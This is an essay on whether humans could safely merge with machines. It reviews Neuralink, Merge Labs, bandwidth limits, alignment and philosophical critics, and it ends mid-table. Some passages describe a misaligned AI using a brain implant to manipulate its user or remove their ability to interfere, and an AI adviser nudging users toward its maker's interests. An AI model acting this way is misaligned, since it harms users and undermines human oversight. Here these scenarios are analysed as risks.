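# Could Humans Safely Handle the Power of Merging with Machines?

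## What merging with machines means and what handling it safely would require

Merging with machines means joining a human mind to machine intelligence so closely that the two think and act as one agent. The idea belongs to transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go far beyond present human limits. The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, where he hoped that humanity as a whole would learn to transcend itself. In 1990 the philosopher Max More used it to name a worked-out philosophy, and in 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to promote it. At that time, merger was discussed mostly in essays and science fiction. Today a few companies pursue it with investors' money, which gives some urgency to an older worry about whether human judgement and morals could cope with the power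 that a merger would bring.

What transhumanists call enhancement raises an ability above a person's normal level, whereas medical treatment restores an ability lost to illness or injury. Cognitive enhancement improves memory, attention, reasoning or speed of thought beyond that level. Moral enhancement would use biological or technical means to make people act better towards others. One device may both treat and enhance. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of the brain-interface company Merge Labs, says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines* that restoration and augmentation lie on a continuum, and that the technology that now restores lost functions will eventually create new ones.

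Two terms from AI research also recur in the debate. Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment is how well an AI system's goals match what the people it serves want or value. Many who favour merging expect superintelligence, are not sure it will be aligned, and would rather join it than compete with it. Alignment would still matter after a merger, because part of the resulting agent would be an AI system.

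### Three routes

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), implanted electrodes send current into a chosen brain region. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026), an editorial in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, describes the use of DBS for Parkinson's disease as routine worldwide. Implants that read brain signals are newer. *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, follows Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and software turns it into cursor movements, so Arbaugh can move the cursor by thinking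 about where it should go. This means a great deal to him, though it gives him roughly the same control that other people have with a hand and a mouse.

The benefit of an implant to a healthy person is less clear. Musk mainly cites speed. In *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, Jason Ma (2024) reports that Musk contrasts people, who communicate at a few bits per second, with AI systems that could do so at terabits per second. Musk also talks of vision that extends into the ultraviolet or infrared. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) put human information throughput at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a gigabit per second, a hundred million times as much. They regard the gap as unexplained. An implant that bypasses the muscles should help if the muscles are the bottleneck,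 but its extra capacity would go mostly unused if the limit is how the brain chooses one thought or action at a time.

Early results do not settle this. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Neuralink's figures for one trial participant, who produced 75 English words a minute with a 5.8% error rate in the first week of using a speech implant. At about six characters a word, counting the space, that is 7.5 characters per second. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so the participant was sending roughly 7 or 8 bits per second. That is impressive for a speech implant and just under the ordinary human rate.

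Without any surgery, a person can hand over more and more remembering, planning and deciding to an AI system, until it becomes hard to tell where the person's own thinking stops. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, OpenAI head Sam Altman treats this as a full alternative to electrodes, saying people might merge by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Such reliance would add the system's knowledge and reasoning to the person's own. The 10-bit limit hardly constrains it, because a short instruction can set off a long piece of work. Neuralink's latest prototype depends on this. According to the iXBT report, a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) who can neither move nor speak thinks the words "Hey, Neuralink" and then a task, and the AI agent Grok takes over the operating system to carry it out. Engineers tried it in a 72-hour session at the participant's home. The implant carries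 a sentence or so, and the added power comes from the agent. The user is still delegating, as one would to an assistant, which falls short of a merger.

The third route is a digital mind, one that runs on a computer. Here the term mostly means an emulation, a working copy of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, build a model from the scan, and run the model. Nobody has done this with a human brain. An emulation could in principle run faster than the original, make copies of itself, keep backups, and connect to other software without electrodes.

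The routes also differ in how easily a person could reverse them, which affects safety. A heavy user of AI can stop, though perhaps with weaker skills than before. Surgeons can remove an implant, at some risk. An emulation has no biological self to return to, and neither does the person who chose emulation if the scan destroyed their brain.

### Who proposes it

Altman's essay is the best-known short statement of the idea. He thinks the merge "has already started", since phones direct people's days and social media feeds shape their moods. He expects it to continue gradually and become much stranger. He calls it "probably our best-case scenario" because he thinks two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict.

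Axios' *Elon Musk*, a report on a television interview, says Musk described "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" as Neuralink's long-term aspiration and put it about a decade away. Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) quotes him as saying in court in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, that an AI-human symbiosis could bring about an AI that is better for humanity. Ma reports that Musk would consider augmenting healthy people only after thousands of patients had used implants for years and the risks had proved low. But Musk also plans to give those patients communication faster than normal ("Let's give people superpowers"), so enhancement would begin inside the medical programme.

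Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026, reportedly takes its name from Altman's vision. The launch text, preserved in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs*, gives the mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". The company wants to increase the bandwidth of BCIs, and the share of the brain they cover, by several orders of magnitude without placing implants in brain tissue. Its founders told Core Memory that proteins inside the neurons would signal each cell's activity and ultrasound would detect those signals. Ultrasound reaches many centimetres into the brain, while today's electrodes reach a few millimetres. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI had joined the first funding round and named Altman as a co-founder in a personal capacity. The round raised $252 million. Core Memory, whose writer had introduced Altman to Norman, nevertheless judged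 that most of the technologies involved do not yet exist in a form fit even for a mainstream medical device. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

Others have taken the idea to wider audiences. In his 2026 TED conference talk in Vancouver, *Why humans should merge with AI*, D. Scott Phoenix urged people to "eat the AI". The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted the opening of a Politico article on the talk, which quotes Phoenix as calling "the merger of humans and AI" the next major transition. He predicted that a colleague would get a chip first and that everyone else would hold out for a while, as people did with smartphones, and then give in. The article found good reason for scepticism about how soon this would happen. Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports that Kurzweil, long the most prominent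 prophet of merger, has joined Subsense, a company that wants to get a BCI into the brain through inhaled nanoparticles. He said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. Parmy Olson's *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence.

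Nearly all of these people founded, fund or run companies that would gain from a merger, so their statements are good evidence of what they intend but poor evidence that people could handle it. They also stretch the meaning of "merge". Musk told Axios that phones and computers already form a "tertiary layer" of the mind, and on Altman's usage most people alive have begun to merge. This makes merging look like a continuation of something familiar. The process may well be gradual, but it can still end somewhere very different from where it began. Experience with phones may be a poor guide to an agent in which nobody, including the person concerned, can separate the human's decisions from the machine's.

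### Three ways to handle power badly

Power here means the ability to bring about what one wants, even against resistance. People can handle it badly in three ways.

Misuse means using power with the intent to harm. A police officer who looks up a former partner's new address in an official database knowingly misuses a small power.

Error means causing harm by mistake, as when a nurse misplaces a decimal point and gives ten times the right dose. In a merged person, the mistake could also arise in the machine or in the communication between human and machine. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay on the MIT computing college's website that supports the use of AI in neural interfaces, lists wrongly decoded intentions among the risks. This is a real danger in Merge Labs' design because, according to OpenAI, AI would interpret the user's intent from limited and noisy signals. Such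 a system has to guess, and when it guesses wrong, the user appears to have done something they did not intend.

Value drift is a change in what a person wants. A young lawyer joins a large firm to pay off her debts before she goes back to legal aid, and ten years later she no longer wants to go back. She may have grown wiser, or the firm may have changed her in ways her younger self would have fought. Only the second is a failure, and she can't easily tell which happened, because she judges with the values she has now. Altman touches on the same difficulty in a footnote to his essay, where he writes that the internet has worn down his attention span. He says he can still remember having one, while his friends' young children do not know to miss it.

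Misuse, error and drift require different precautions. Laws and background checks help against misuse, and testing and slow introduction help against error. Neither does much about drift, since a person whose values have shifted may intend no harm, make no mistakes and report complete satisfaction. Detecting drift requires comparing the person with their earlier self, relying on other people or on commitments the person made beforehand.

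The more power a merger gives a person, the more reliable that person would have to be. Someone no more prone to bad decisions than other people could still become far more dangerous than they are. Expected harm is roughly the number of decisions a person makes, times the share that go wrong, times the average damage each bad one does. Suppose a merger let a person make a hundred times as many consequential decisions, and each bad one did ten times the damage. The share that go wrong would have to fall a thousandfold to keep expected harm the same.

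Safety also depends on how many people merge. If each merged person had a one-in-a-million chance per year of deliberately causing a catastrophe, any one of them would look very safe. But among a million such people acting independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. These figures are illustrative and leave out anything merged people might do to prevent harm or stop one another. Still, they show that a technology meant for everybody has to meet a much stricter safety standard than one used by a single careful volunteer.

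### Why all the evidence is indirect

Nobody has merged with a machine in the strong sense, in which person and machine think and act as one agent, so every claim about how merged people would behave is inferred from something else. These inferences share a weakness called distributional shift, a move to situations unlike those in which a mind or system was formed and tested. For example, a driver who learned on dry roads may have real skill and a good record, but neither is strong evidence of how well they will first drive on ice.

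| Kind of evidence | What it covers | What must also hold for it to bear on merged people |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | What follows if certain premises about minds, motives and technology are true | The premises are true of merged minds, which nobody can yet check |
| Experiment | Ordinary volunteers with a little power, or a mild enhancement, for a short time | Effects keep their direction when the change is far larger and permanent |
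| Clinical case | Patients who live with altered brains, sometimes for years | Healthy people would respond as patients do, and devices that add abilities would act like devices that restore them |
| Observation of AI users | Habits and skills of people who use AI as a separate tool | Closer contact would strengthen the same effects without changing their kind |
| Survey | What people say they want, fear or would accept | They would act as they say once the technology was on offer |

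Clinical cases are the closest to merging with machines in one respect, because the patients have a device in their brains, but they gain little power over other people. Experiments on power do study people who hold power over others, but without any change to their brains.

Misuse of small powers is also a better guide to how people would handle a merger than good use is. People who misuse small powers would have no obvious reason to stop when given a larger one, while good use may depend on police, colleagues and the need to get on with others, all of which a merger could weaken. However, a merger might also change the people themselves, and if it made them wiser or kinder, the record of unmerged humans would be weaker evidence of how they would behave.

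## The transhumanist case for merging and its critics

Supporters of merging offer three main arguments. The first is that merging would let people keep up with machines. The second is that it would make people capable enough to solve problems they can't solve now, including AI alignment. The third is that those who resist may simply prefer what they are used to. Only the first depends on joining minds to machines, since the other two support any strong enhancement of the mind, including a genetic one.

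### Keeping up with machines

The blogger Tim Urban gave the fullest statement of this parity argument in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 essay that draws on interviews with Musk. In steps, it runs:

1. Somebody will build AI far more intelligent than any unaided person, and nobody can prevent this.
2. If that AI stays separate from people, they will lose control of their future, either to the AI or to the few who own it.
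3. People who join their minds to AI closely enough will share its abilities, and it will act on their will.
4. If billions of people do this, none of them can dominate the rest.
5. Therefore people should merge, and should be able to do so before superintelligence is far advanced.

Musk reluctantly concluded that nobody can stop AI. In 2015 he told Urban that people should not build superintelligence at all. Two years later he said his warnings had no effect, so he would try to help AI turn out well. Altman also thinks that the process "probably cannot be stopped". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a newsletter essay that favours fusing people with machines, adds that strict limits would require government surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale. These are forecasts about politics, and if governments did agree to hold AI back, people would have much less reason to merge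 in a hurry.

Musk told Urban that people who stay separate from AI would end up useless or like a pet, perhaps a house cat, and that a house cat would be a good outcome. He thinks everything depends on bandwidth, because the slower the communication, the more the AI remains something "other" and the more likely it is to turn on people. With a fast enough link, he argues, a person whose AI solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves, just as a hungry person says "I'm hungry" rather than attributing the hunger to their limbic system (the parts of the brain most involved in emotion and drives). Urban admits that he understood this idea one night but no longer did by the next day.

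The argument that merging is safe if many people do it rests on a comparison with Superman. Musk says that all would be well if everyone came from Krypton, but that a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. Urban adds that many Supermen would keep one another in check. This is plausible if one of them wants to rule, because the others can band together and resist. But if destroying is easier than protecting, the others are much less help against one who only wants to destroy, and each additional Superman adds to the danger. Altman hopes that merging would produce "one team" whose members all care about one another's well-being, but humans already belong to one species and still fight each other.

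Access also has to be wide from early on. Musk's goal is for everyone who wants an AI extension to get one, which would mean billions of people. But some will get one years before others, and during those years a few people would hold the kind of advantage that the argument warns against.

### The slow partner

If one half of a merged agent thinks far more slowly than the other, the fast half must either wait or go ahead without it. The Conversation published this bottleneck objection in 2017, about a week after Musk suggested that people become cyborgs to stay relevant. According to the article, people might at first fill gaps in what the machine can do, but there would be less and less reason to include them as the machine improved.

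Zheng and Meister measure a person's information rate by how many different actions the person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that do not matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. At Shannon's one bit per letter, a fast typist's ten characters a second come to 10 bits per second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in information at a similar rate while studying the cube beforehand, which needs hardly any movement. This suggests that the fingers are not the main limit, as Musk claims they are. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a record holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds absorbed 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Other activities give similar figures.

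| Activity | Bits per second | Time for one megabyte, without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 | 19 days |
| Typing English | 10 | 9 days |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 8 days |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 5 days |
| Speaking | 39 | just over 2 days |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 2 to 3 days |

The times are calculated from file size. A megabyte, roughly a small digital photograph, is 8 million bits. At 10 bits per second, a gigabyte would take 25 years. The rates differ by a factor of about nine, so "about 10" is only a rough figure, but even the highest is far below the terabits per second that Musk attributes to machines.

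Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich inner life they could express if they had a faster outlet. A person could do or think any of about a thousand things in a given second, which makes it feel as if they could do them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

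The biomedical engineer Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious. Jiang argues that more electrodes would help by reducing decoding errors and shortening the path from intention to action. But the gains shrink as the limit becomes how fast the user can form the next goal and confirm that the decoded words are what they meant. Jiang also points out that all the measured rates come from people acting through ordinary bodies. Thought itself could be faster than those rates, though nobody has shown that it is.

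In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle defends implants with high data rates on other grounds. He describes a game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop if they see a cat and the right hoop if they see a dog. The decision carries one bit, but the fun is in seeing and throwing, and a paralysed person who wants to play again wants those too. Angle works at Paradromics, which makes such implants, so he has a commercial reason to dispute the low rate, but he uses it as a premise and remarks that if some part of us needs replacing, it may be our thinking. His argument is a good case for better medical implants, but it doesn't support the hope that people could think as fast as AI.

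### Steering

Defenders of merging can accept the low rate and reply that people need only steer. Zheng and Meister observe that a paralysed person could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words, if the robot predicted what she was likely to want. Jiang explains how a slow stream of choices can control something complicated. A skilled cube solver chooses a turn only a few times a second, while practised movements, the spinal cord and the sense of touch guide the fingers. A short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation, and a prime minister directs a country with a few thousand words a day.

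The reply shows that a slow human could be very powerful, but not that the human would still be in charge. Ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 options, but something has to draw up the options and fill in everything the choice leaves open. In Jiang's examples, this is done by parts of the body, such as a hand, that have no aims of their own. In a merged agent, an AI system trained by a company would do it.

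Checking the machine's work does not solve the problem, because people read too slowly. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a 500-word page holds about 2,500 bits and takes 60 to 90 seconds to read. If an AI system produced a page a second, its human partner could read at best about one page in sixty, and would depend on the system to pick the right one.

In *AI AS IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish an enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from a useful tool. A calculator gives its owner the right answer without improving the owner's arithmetic. By that standard, someone who only steers an AI system has an extraordinary tool but has not become as intelligent as the machine.

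A faster link also wouldn't keep a person level with AI for long. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav considers an implant that makes people twice as good at supervising AI, an advantage that disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. When Urban raised the difference in speed with Musk, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct", which may justify wanting a better interface but not expecting parity with AI.

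### Would the machine have to be aligned already?

A person who steers a machine has to trust it with whatever they don't specify, so the parity argument seems to assume that the machine is already aligned. If it is aligned with its user, merging adds little safety, because it would also do what the user asked through a keyboard. If it is misaligned, merging gives it a route into the user's brain.

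niplav spells out the second possibility. An AI system with goals of its own would have a reason to remove the human's ability to interfere with them, and an implant that writes to the brain might give it the means. People have long practice in resisting manipulation through speech, because other people have always tried it. They have had none in resisting manipulation of their neurons. An implant that only reads the brain would rule out direct takeover, though the system could still learn a lot about how to persuade its user. Under *We have to Upgrade*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum known for its discussions of AI risk, one commenter makes the same point more briefly: an AI that nobody trusts should not get access to human brains, and one that wants to help will understand speech.

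Musk answers that the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system, and so would not be a separate party. niplav calls this comparison leaky, because a brain does not contain a more intelligent optimiser with different goals from the rest. A further difference is that the cortex and the limbic system die together, which gives them a common interest, while an AI system could outlive its user.

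A better defence is that alignment comes in degrees and that implants could help produce it. niplav lists several ways this might happen. A person with an implant might signal how desirable various outcomes are, so that the AI could learn from the signals, or might follow the AI's reasoning in real time and spot trouble. Or people might do the long-term planning, where bad aims would do the most damage, and leave the short-term work to the AI. These are reasonable research ideas, and collecting them led niplav to consider implant research about one and a half times as valuable for alignment as before. But niplav remained unconvinced, partly because nobody had written down how a merger was supposed to lead to a good outcome. Erler and Müller also find the details of Musk's proposal unclear.

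Even if alignment were solved, the worry that a few owners would control AI would remain, since an aligned AI could serve a tyrant. However, wide access to AI systems would address that worry as well as wide access to implants would, and it wouldn't require surgery.

### Abler people to solve alignment

The commenter who warned against giving AI access to brains also thought that enhanced people could keep up with advanced AI for only a few weeks or months. Any benefit would therefore have to come earlier, through better decisions about the first such systems. This leads to the second argument for enhancement, which does not require people to match AI at all:

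1. People alive today cannot work out, in the time left, how to build superintelligence that is good for humanity.
2. Much abler people could.
3. Some technique can produce such people soon enough.
4. Therefore developing that technique should be an urgent priority.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, had taken up a version of this idea by 2023. According to another commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, he suggested enhancing human intelligence as a strategy, especially alongside a real slowdown in AI.

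Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who moved from alignment research to this subject, makes the case in more detail in a LessWrong post on amplifying human intelligence. He wants there to be many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, that is about one person in a trillion, so a world of eight billion would probably not contain even one. He expects to achieve this through germline engineering, which means choosing or editing the genes of sperm, eggs or embryos. Genetic scores explain over 12% of the variation in IQ, which implies a correlation of a little over one third between score and IQ. Selecting for a score ten standard deviations above average should therefore raise IQ by a little over three standard deviations, or 50 points, which would be a huge gain but only about half his target.

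The main difficulty is time, because the children would have to grow up. *We have to Upgrade*, which favors brain-computer interfaces, guessed that people would be able to upgrade themselves in about fifteen years but would lose control of AI in about six. It stressed that both guesses were very uncertain, but if they are right, upgrades would come about nine years too late. One reply put the chance of an upgrade within fifteen years at essentially zero, because nobody can yet do anything similar even for chimpanzees. The plan therefore requires someone to slow AI down first, which fits Yudkowsky's version but contradicts the parity argument's claim that nobody can slow it down.

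The argument also does little to recommend merging. Benson-Tilsen thinks brain emulation is more likely than his other methods to produce altered or alien values, because engineers would copy what they could and fill in the rest with whatever seemed to work. He adds that even partial success could produce a dangerous advance in AI.

More capable people might also make the problem worse. niplav notes that the people now building advanced AI are already very intelligent, and that if they got the same implants as alignment researchers, both kinds of work would speed up and there might be no net benefit. Giving the implants only to alignment researchers would avoid this, but the parity argument requires wide access so that no small group pulls ahead. Someone who accepts both arguments has to favour giving the implants to a small group first and everyone else later, and has to trust the small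 group to share them.

### The reversal test

The third argument is about why people say no. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, ask readers to imagine a medically safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Many people feel that using it would turn out badly. To test whether this feeling comes from status quo bias, a preference for the current state of things just because it is current, Bostrom and Ord ask the reverse question of whether it would be good if everyone became somewhat less intelligent.

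Most people would say no. Let V(x) be how well things go overall when human intelligence is at level x, and let x₀ be its present level. Someone who opposes both a rise and a fall of size d is claiming that

V(x₀ + d) < V(x₀) and V(x₀ − d) < V(x₀).

This puts present intelligence at or near a local optimum. Few of the many levels intelligence could have had can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if ours were one. The person needs to explain that coincidence, and if they cannot, bias becomes a likely explanation for their view.

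An opponent may object that the change itself would be risky or costly. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), people are bad at estimating risks and tend to overrate the costs of change, partly because of the bias in question. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second story, the double reversal test. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors offer a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and nearly everyone would accept it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than ever before. Almost nobody thinks they should add more poison to the water to prevent this, which suggests that people never objected to the higher intelligence itself. Bostrom and Ord conclude that, judged by its consequences,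 the case for cognitive enhancement is very strong.

Bostrom and Ord do not claim that preferring the status quo is always a mistake. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal Test*, they grant that opponents can often meet their challenge. One possible reply, discussed by Benson-Tilsen, relies on Algernon's law, according to which a change to the brain that evolution could have made but did not probably brings no net reproductive advantage. This weakens the charge of coincidence, because natural selection pushes traits towards an optimum. But that optimum is for leaving descendants in past environments, and people now want other things and have more food to run a larger brain. The philosopher Clarke (2016) argues that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

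Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is hard to apply to merging. Their example assumes that the method is safe, but people disagree about whether merging is safe. The test also works best on a single quantity that can go up or down, while merging would change intelligence, power over others and dependence on a company all at once. The reverse of merging would be to rely on machines less than people do now. If someone opposes merging but would welcome less reliance on machines, the test gives no reason to accuse them of status quo bias, because they want the status quo to change.

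The test is also better suited to judging whether a trait should be increased than by how much. Even if slightly more intelligence would be an improvement, a very large increase could go past the best level. This is a particular concern with power, because courts, police forces and elections all depend on no single person being able to overpower the rest. These institutions could adapt more easily to a gradual change than to a sudden one.

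### Critics who fear harm to others

Most philosophical critics of enhancement wrote about genes and drugs, but their concerns also apply to merging with machines. Some critics predict that enhanced people would harm unenhanced people, and evidence that merging was safe would answer this objection.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights depend on a belief that all people share a human essence that matters more than differences in talent or colour. He later asked what rights some people would claim if they turned themselves into something superior, and what rights would remain for the others. Merged people might govern everyone else as adults govern children, believing it was for the best.

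In reply, Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argues that humans and posthumans could both have dignity and full moral standing. Societies have extended equal standing to groups they once excluded, and the law already treats people of very unequal ability as equals. Morally, this may well be right, but Fukuyama fears what the stronger party would do. Many excluded groups won their rights partly because they could strike, vote or rebel, and people without implants might have no comparable leverage against merged ones.

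In a 2013 article, Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who accepts moderate enhancement, suggested that a sufficiently enhanced being might matter more morally than a person, just as a person matters more than a mouse. It could then be right to sacrifice ordinary people for such beings, much as people now sacrifice mice in medical research. Ordinary people would suffer terribly even though the enhanced beings meant no harm, as they saw it, and made no moral mistake. The usual reply is that anyone who can reason and be held to account has full moral status, and greater intelligence adds nothing to it, but this argument would protect ordinary people only if merged people accepted it.

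In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to parents choosing their child's genes. He argues that such a child can challenge its upbringing but not its genome, and so cannot see itself as the sole author of its own life. Transhumanists answer that nobody chooses their own genes, and that leaving them to chance is no better for the child than letting a parent choose. They can also point out that an adult who gets an implant chooses it for themselves. This second answer does not apply to Benson-Tilsen's plan, because he admits that the babies in it could not consent.

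Habermas's concern applies even to adults once they have the implant, because its maker could keep changing the software that takes part in their thinking. Erler and Müller warn that a company might program an AI adviser to nudge users towards its own interests. Although users can ignore an adviser they recognise as one, they could hardly ignore a nudge that felt like their own idea, which is how Musk says the AI layer should feel.

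Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, predicts in *The Case Against Perfection* that people who had engineered their own advantages would see less reason to share risks with others. He argues that people do so now, through insurance and welfare, partly because anyone might fall ill or lose a job, and because they know their talents are largely luck. A transhumanist can reply that many rich people support public welfare even though they already have less to fear than the poor. Nobody knows how much of that support would remain if enhanced people had far less to fear than any rich person does now.

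### Objections to a safe merger

Sandel objects mainly to the attitude behind enhancement, which he thinks is bad even when it produces good results. He sees the drive to enhance as a wish for mastery and a refusal to accept that life and talent are partly gifts. Bostrom answers that nature's gifts also include cancer and dementia, which nobody thinks people should accept. Leon Kass, a bioethicist who shares much of Sandel's outlook, concedes that respect for what is given is not enough to determine what people may change. He also worries about the means of enhancement. When people achieve something by practice, they can understand how their effort led to the result, which helps make the achievement theirs. A person whose AI layer supplied an answer might wrongly feel that they had worked it out.

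Agar objects to radical enhancement, which he defines in *Humanity's End* (2010) as raising important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He argues that much of what people value makes sense only within a human life. Friendship, sport and raising children might mean little to a being that thought a million times faster. The title of Bostrom's essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) suggests a reply, by comparing becoming posthuman to growing up. A small child cannot see the point of philosophy or romantic love and would hate to give up its toys, yet few adults wish they had stayed small children. The comparison is a good one, but billions of adults have already experienced the life that children grow into and can describe it to them, while nobody can describe life after a merger.

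Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, thinks that merging would replace humanity. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, notes that Sam Altman once spoke of uploading brains into the cloud and said he would love it. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories directly, so Torres regards them as a new species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the future Altman calls good would end in human extinction. One reply is that nobody need die. If people freely chose to change, and their descendants led good lives, the end of the biological species might be no worse than the end of earlier human forms that evolved into ours. This reply assumes that an uploaded person survives the process, which the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts.

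The case for merging also assumes that people can choose freely. Torres expects the rich to reserve uploading for themselves, citing their bunkers and gated communities. That is a guess about motives, and a company that could sell a merger to billions of customers would have a strong reason to do so. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, also claims that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital successors to take over. The number is rhetoric, but the point about consent doesn't depend on it, because a person who declines an implant has still not agreed to live in a world run by people who accepted one.

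Advocates of merging have not always been clear about which future they want. In 2017 Altman described humanity as a possible "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed, and he proposed merging as the way to avoid this. In October 2026, Torres reports, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The one-line post is open to several readings, and Musk may have meant it lightly. If it is taken at face value, he was calling the outcome that the parity argument was supposed to prevent a success.

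## Would smarter people be more dangerous without better morals?

In a 2008 paper and in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people smarter could end in disaster unless their morals improved too. They do not oppose enhancement in general, and Savulescu has argued that there is a moral duty to provide genetic enhancements that make people's lives go better. Both men also want scientists to look for drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, an approach they call moral bioenhancement. They worry about raising ability alone, which is the aim of most plans for merging with machines.

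### Easier to harm than to help

The argument starts from the claim that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do equally great good. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, observe that most drivers could kill several people any day by steering into a crowd, but may never have the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, since it depends on many conditions. A killer needs to remove only one, but nobody can secure them all.

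The bioethicist John Harris thinks this is plainly wrong. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) describes Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people in December 2009. Persson and Savulescu had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. Schuringa probably saved about nine times as many in a comparable time. Smallpox vaccines saved many millions.

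Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer has to wait until lives are in danger, and that few people are ever in Schuringa's position. The campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas a deliberate release of the virus could start a global epidemic much faster. Harris is right that a defence can save as many lives as an attack would take. But sudden attacks still have an advantage, because the attacker chooses the time and place and the defence has to be ready beforehand.

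*The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) argues that moral feelings evolved in small societies whose simple tools affected only the immediate surroundings and the near future. People therefore care most about relatives, people they meet every day and sufferers they can see. Their sympathy hardly grows when the number of victims rises from one to a hundred, though helping a hundred may take a hundred times the resources. They also feel little responsibility for harms to which each person adds only a little, such as climate change.

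Persson and Savulescu think that moral education has achieved little since the time of Confucius and Socrates, compared with the progress of technology. But they also quote a calculation by the psychologist Steven Pinker that casts doubt on this. If the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same share of people as wars in a typical tribal society, two billion people would have died instead of 100 million. Anthropologists dispute the tribal estimates, but if they are even roughly right, people became far less likely to die in war without any change to their biology. Persson and Savulescu answer that weapons have become so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could wipe out all life.

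In the middle of the twentieth century, a few states acquired weapons that could destroy the world. In the last step of their argument, Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to gain such power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the science behind these weapons. A population of billions is bound to include a few people who would use them, so Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that moral enhancement was urgent and should be compulsory once it was safe and effective.

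### Eighty people in eight billion

Suppose that one person in 100 million, or 80 people in a world of eight billion, wants to cause a global catastrophe. These 80 do no great damage as long as none of them can get the means. If c is the share of people who have the means, and wanting a catastrophe is unrelated to being able to cause one, the chance that at least one of the 80 is able is 1 − (1 − c)^80.

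| Share of people able to cause a catastrophe | Number able | Average number both willing and able | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 0.00008 | 0.008% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 8 | 99.98% |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 80 | 100% |

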